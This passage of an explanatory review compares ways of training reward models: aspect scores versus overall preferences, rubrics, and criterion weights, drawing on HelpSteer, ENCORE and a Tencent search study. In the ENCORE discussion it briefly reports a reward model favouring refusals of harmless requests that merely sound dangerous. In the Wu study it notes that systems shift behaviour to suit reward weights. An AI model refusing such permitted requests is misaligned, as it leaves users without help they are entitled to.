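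The ratings in HelpSteer2 also suggest why the separate aspects might add little. Correctness correlated at 0.94 with helpfulness, so knowing both scores was hardly more useful than knowing one. The halo effect may account for some of this, since the same people gave all five scores. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left few incoherent responses to learn from. Complexity and verbosity correlated only weakly with helpfulness (0.18 and 0.06).

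### Scores and choices for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison. Raters scored both responses to a prompt on the five aspects, then chose between them, with three degrees of preference from "slightly better" to "much better". The researchers could therefore train reward models on either scores or choices from the same dataset. All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

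| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---:|
| Scores for all five aspects | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring the degree of preference | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by the degree of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by the degree of preference, so a pair with a "much better" response counted three times as much as one with a "slightly better" response.

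Training on all five aspects was 0.6 points worse than training on helpfulness alone. The reported results have no margins of error, but a score of 93% on 2,985 tasks has a margin of roughly 0.9 points, so the difference may be chance. There is no sign that the four extra aspects helped. The gain from combining formats came from using two kinds of overall judgement, a score and a choice between two responses. These contain partly different information, since raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

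Training on the raters' written reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write reasons before naming the better response scored 88.1%, while a model of the same type trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%.

Asking about aspects may still be useful. The raters scored correctness and the other aspects before they chose between responses, so the priming effect that Hosking and colleagues found may have shaped their choices. The experiment shows that the aspect scores added nothing as training targets, but not whether the overall judgements would have been worse if the raters hadn't scored the aspects first.

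### Overall preferences in the 2025 dataset

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped the aspect scores from the dataset they describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They stress the need for more varied tasks and expert raters, but their main text doesn't explain why they dropped the scores. A likely reason is that helpfulness alone had worked at least as well as five aspects in the 2024 results. The researchers had also noted that a single score avoids conflicts between aspects and the need to choose weights.

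The instructions to raters still named aspects to consider. For programming tasks, raters with software engineering experience had to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual guidelines, then give one overall preference.

The results for programming show a drawback of combining these qualities. The researchers tested their reward models on RM-Bench, whose "hard" tasks pair a correct response with an incorrect one that is longer or has more formatting. A model trained only on the programming preferences got 52.2% of these right, barely better than guessing. One trained on science and mathematics preferences got 70.1%, with about half as much data. On the "easy" tasks, where the correct response is the one that is longer or has more formatting, the programming model did better, with 94.0% against 90.6%.

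Wang and colleagues suggest that the programming model did poorly on tests of correct code because of the instructions about comments and style. Readable code is a reasonable goal, and their raters may have judged it well. But a developer who later needs a reward model for correctness alone can't train one on these preferences. If the raters had scored correctness separately, the developer could have done so without collecting new ratings.

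### When detailed ratings did worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared two types of reward model for images that AI systems had generated from written prompts. Nine people had scored each of about 5,000 images from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it. One type of model learned to predict the average score directly from the image and prompt. The other first predicted up to 12 aspects, such as whether the image was distorted and whether it contained the objects in the prompt, and then combined these predictions in a weighted sum. The researchers learned the weights from the same human scores.

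The direct model predicted people's scores better with the same number of images. It also needed only one label per image instead of 12, so its advantage was even larger for a fixed budget.

But the difference almost disappeared in a second test. Each model picked the images it rated highest from a new set, and people compared the picks. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the two-stage model's choice in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. Detailed ratings didn't clearly make the chosen images worse, but they gave no benefit to justify the extra cost.

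Collins and colleagues then ran a test in which they knew exactly which aspects mattered, because they labelled each image good or bad using their own rule, based on how photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic it was. A two-stage model that used these three aspects beat the direct model. Adding the other image aspects made little difference. A model that used only the wrong aspects did much worse than either.

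Four conditions help to explain the results:

- **The list has to include what people care about.** In a two-stage model, the overall score can depend only on the listed aspects. If people dislike an image because a hand has six fingers and no aspect covers hands, the model has no direct way to learn this. NVIDIA's five-aspect model was safer because overall helpfulness was one of its five scores.
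- **The aspect scores have to be accurate.** Other AI models supplied all 12 aspect scores in the image study, and the researchers warn that these may not match human judgement. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people marked the errors themselves.
- **The model has to combine the aspects correctly.** A weighted sum can't represent a rule such as "a distorted image is bad however attractive it is."
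- **The aspects have to be cheap enough.** The budget calculation assumed that every label costs the same. When people compared images, an overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while individual aspects took from 13 seconds (how funny) to 56 (how distorted). The eight image aspects together took about 186 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as the overall judgement instead of eight times.

The medical team can meet the first two conditions more easily because doctors can say which errors matter and look for them. The cost condition is harder to meet, though, because checking correctness takes most of the doctors' time.

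### Rubrics compared with overall judgements

Two studies from 2026 replace a few broad aspects with lists of rules or criteria. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes about race or gender. A language model, Llama 3 70B, scored both responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. A smaller reward model learned to predict these scores and averaged them. For comparison, the researchers trained the same small model on people's overall choices between the responses.

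On the safety tasks in RewardBench, the equal average of the ten rules scored 85.5% and the model trained on overall choices scored 82.7%. Much of the difference came from harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the model trained on overall choices too often rated a refusal higher. With another starting model, however, overall choices did better, at 79.3% against 77.7% for the rules. The comparison also favours the rules because the rule scores came from a much larger language model, and some of that model's own judgement could have carried over.

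Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, worked on Yuanbao Search, a search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent. It selects a set of documents, from which a language model then writes an answer. Language models also write a rubric for each query. Positive criteria describe information that the documents should contain, and negative criteria describe faults they should avoid. If $c_i$ is the weight of a positive criterion and $\eta_j$ is the deduction for a negative one, the score is

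$$\text{score} = \sum_{i\ \text{satisfied}} c_i - \sum_{j\ \text{triggered}} \eta_j$$

People chose the better of two document sets for 2,000 queries. A model judge agreed with them 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. In a separate test, people compared answers from the old search engine with answers from one trained on the rubrics. They rated the new answers better more often than worse, by 8.5 percentage points. But the new system differed from the old one in several ways, so the rubrics may not explain all of the improvement.

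Neither study compares criteria written by people with overall human judgements. In the first study, models supplied the rule scores. In the second, models wrote the rubrics, and the judge without a rubric was also a model. A fairer test would give two groups of doctors the same answers and the same amount of time. One group would judge the answers against physician-written criteria like those in HealthBench, and the other would give overall preferences. The researchers would then train one assistant on each set of ratings, and a third group of doctors would compare the two assistants.

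### How much the weights matter

Lu and colleagues also removed one part of the rubric at a time and measured the judge's agreement with people again.

| Rubric | Agreement | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full rubric | 79.3% | |
| Equal weights | 79.0% | −0.3 |
| One model writes the rubric instead of three | 77.7% | −1.6 |
| No detailed criteria based on the retrieved documents | 74.3% | −5.0 |
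| No negative criteria | 72.8% | −6.5 |

The change from equal weights amounts to about six of the 2,000 pairs, which is well within chance, while removing the negative criteria changed about 130. A likely reason is that a set of documents can contain everything the user needs and also a false price or an outdated claim, and without negative criteria the fault does not lower its score. For the medical assistant, it is more important to include a deduction for dangerous advice than to settle whether clarity should count twice as much as tone.

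The weights given to criteria often have little effect on how outputs rank, because good outputs tend to do well on many criteria at once. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, five with a weight of 3 and five with a weight of 1, and every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5. The weighted and unweighted totals then have a correlation of 0.99. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two totals rank about 95% of pairs of outputs in the same order. If the criteria are unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.89 and the share of pairs ranked in the same order falls to 85%.

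ENCORE shows a larger effect. Li and colleagues noticed that rules with widely spread scores were worse at predicting which response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. They therefore set the weights from each rule's entropy $H_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

A rule whose ratings are spread evenly across five scores has an entropy of 1.61, using natural logarithms. A rule with 90% of its ratings at one score and 10% at another has an entropy of 0.33, so it gets about 1.9 times as much weight as the first rule. This method scored 88.5% on the safety tasks, compared with 86.0% for weights learned by a neural network and 85.5% for equal weights. With the second starting model, it beat equal weights by 5.4 points.

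Weights may have helped less in the search study because its rubrics were specific to each query. ENCORE applied the same ten rules to every prompt. A rule about sexual content probably adds mostly noise to ratings of answers about explosives, so it makes sense to give noisy rules less weight.

But the entropy formula is a risky way to find them. High entropy means that scores are spread out, which can happen because the rater is guessing or because the responses really differ. Li and colleagues' mathematical argument covers only rules that don't score better responses higher, but a rule that uses all five scores equally often could still put every pair in the right order. The item response methods in the previous section instead favour criteria that split the answers evenly. Before using entropy weights, a team should check on its own data that the rules with high entropy are less accurate.

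The formula does at least give more weight to criteria that answers rarely fail. If one medical answer in 200 fails a yes/no criterion on dose safety, that criterion has an entropy of 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a layout criterion that half the answers fail. Dose safety rightly gets more weight than layout, but only about 1.4 times as much. That is far too little for the difference in harm, so doctors would still have to set the weight for dose safety.

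All these tests measured how well a reward score ranks existing outputs. Weights can matter much more once a model trains on the reward, because the model can change its behaviour to suit them. Wu and colleagues trained their question-answering system three times, changing only the weight on relevance. The accuracy and relevance columns show the share of sentences, or parts of sentences, that the reward models judged free of errors.

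| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness score | Average length |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 110 |

Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers shorter and less accurate, even though the weight on accuracy stayed at 0.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward made the system use the source passages less, because background information counted as irrelevant. When they removed the relevance reward, the system copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became 76% longer.

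Two ways of weighting the aspects could rank a medical team's existing answers almost identically and still produce very different assistants. To find out whether they do, the team would have to train a small model with each set of weights and have doctors read what the models write.
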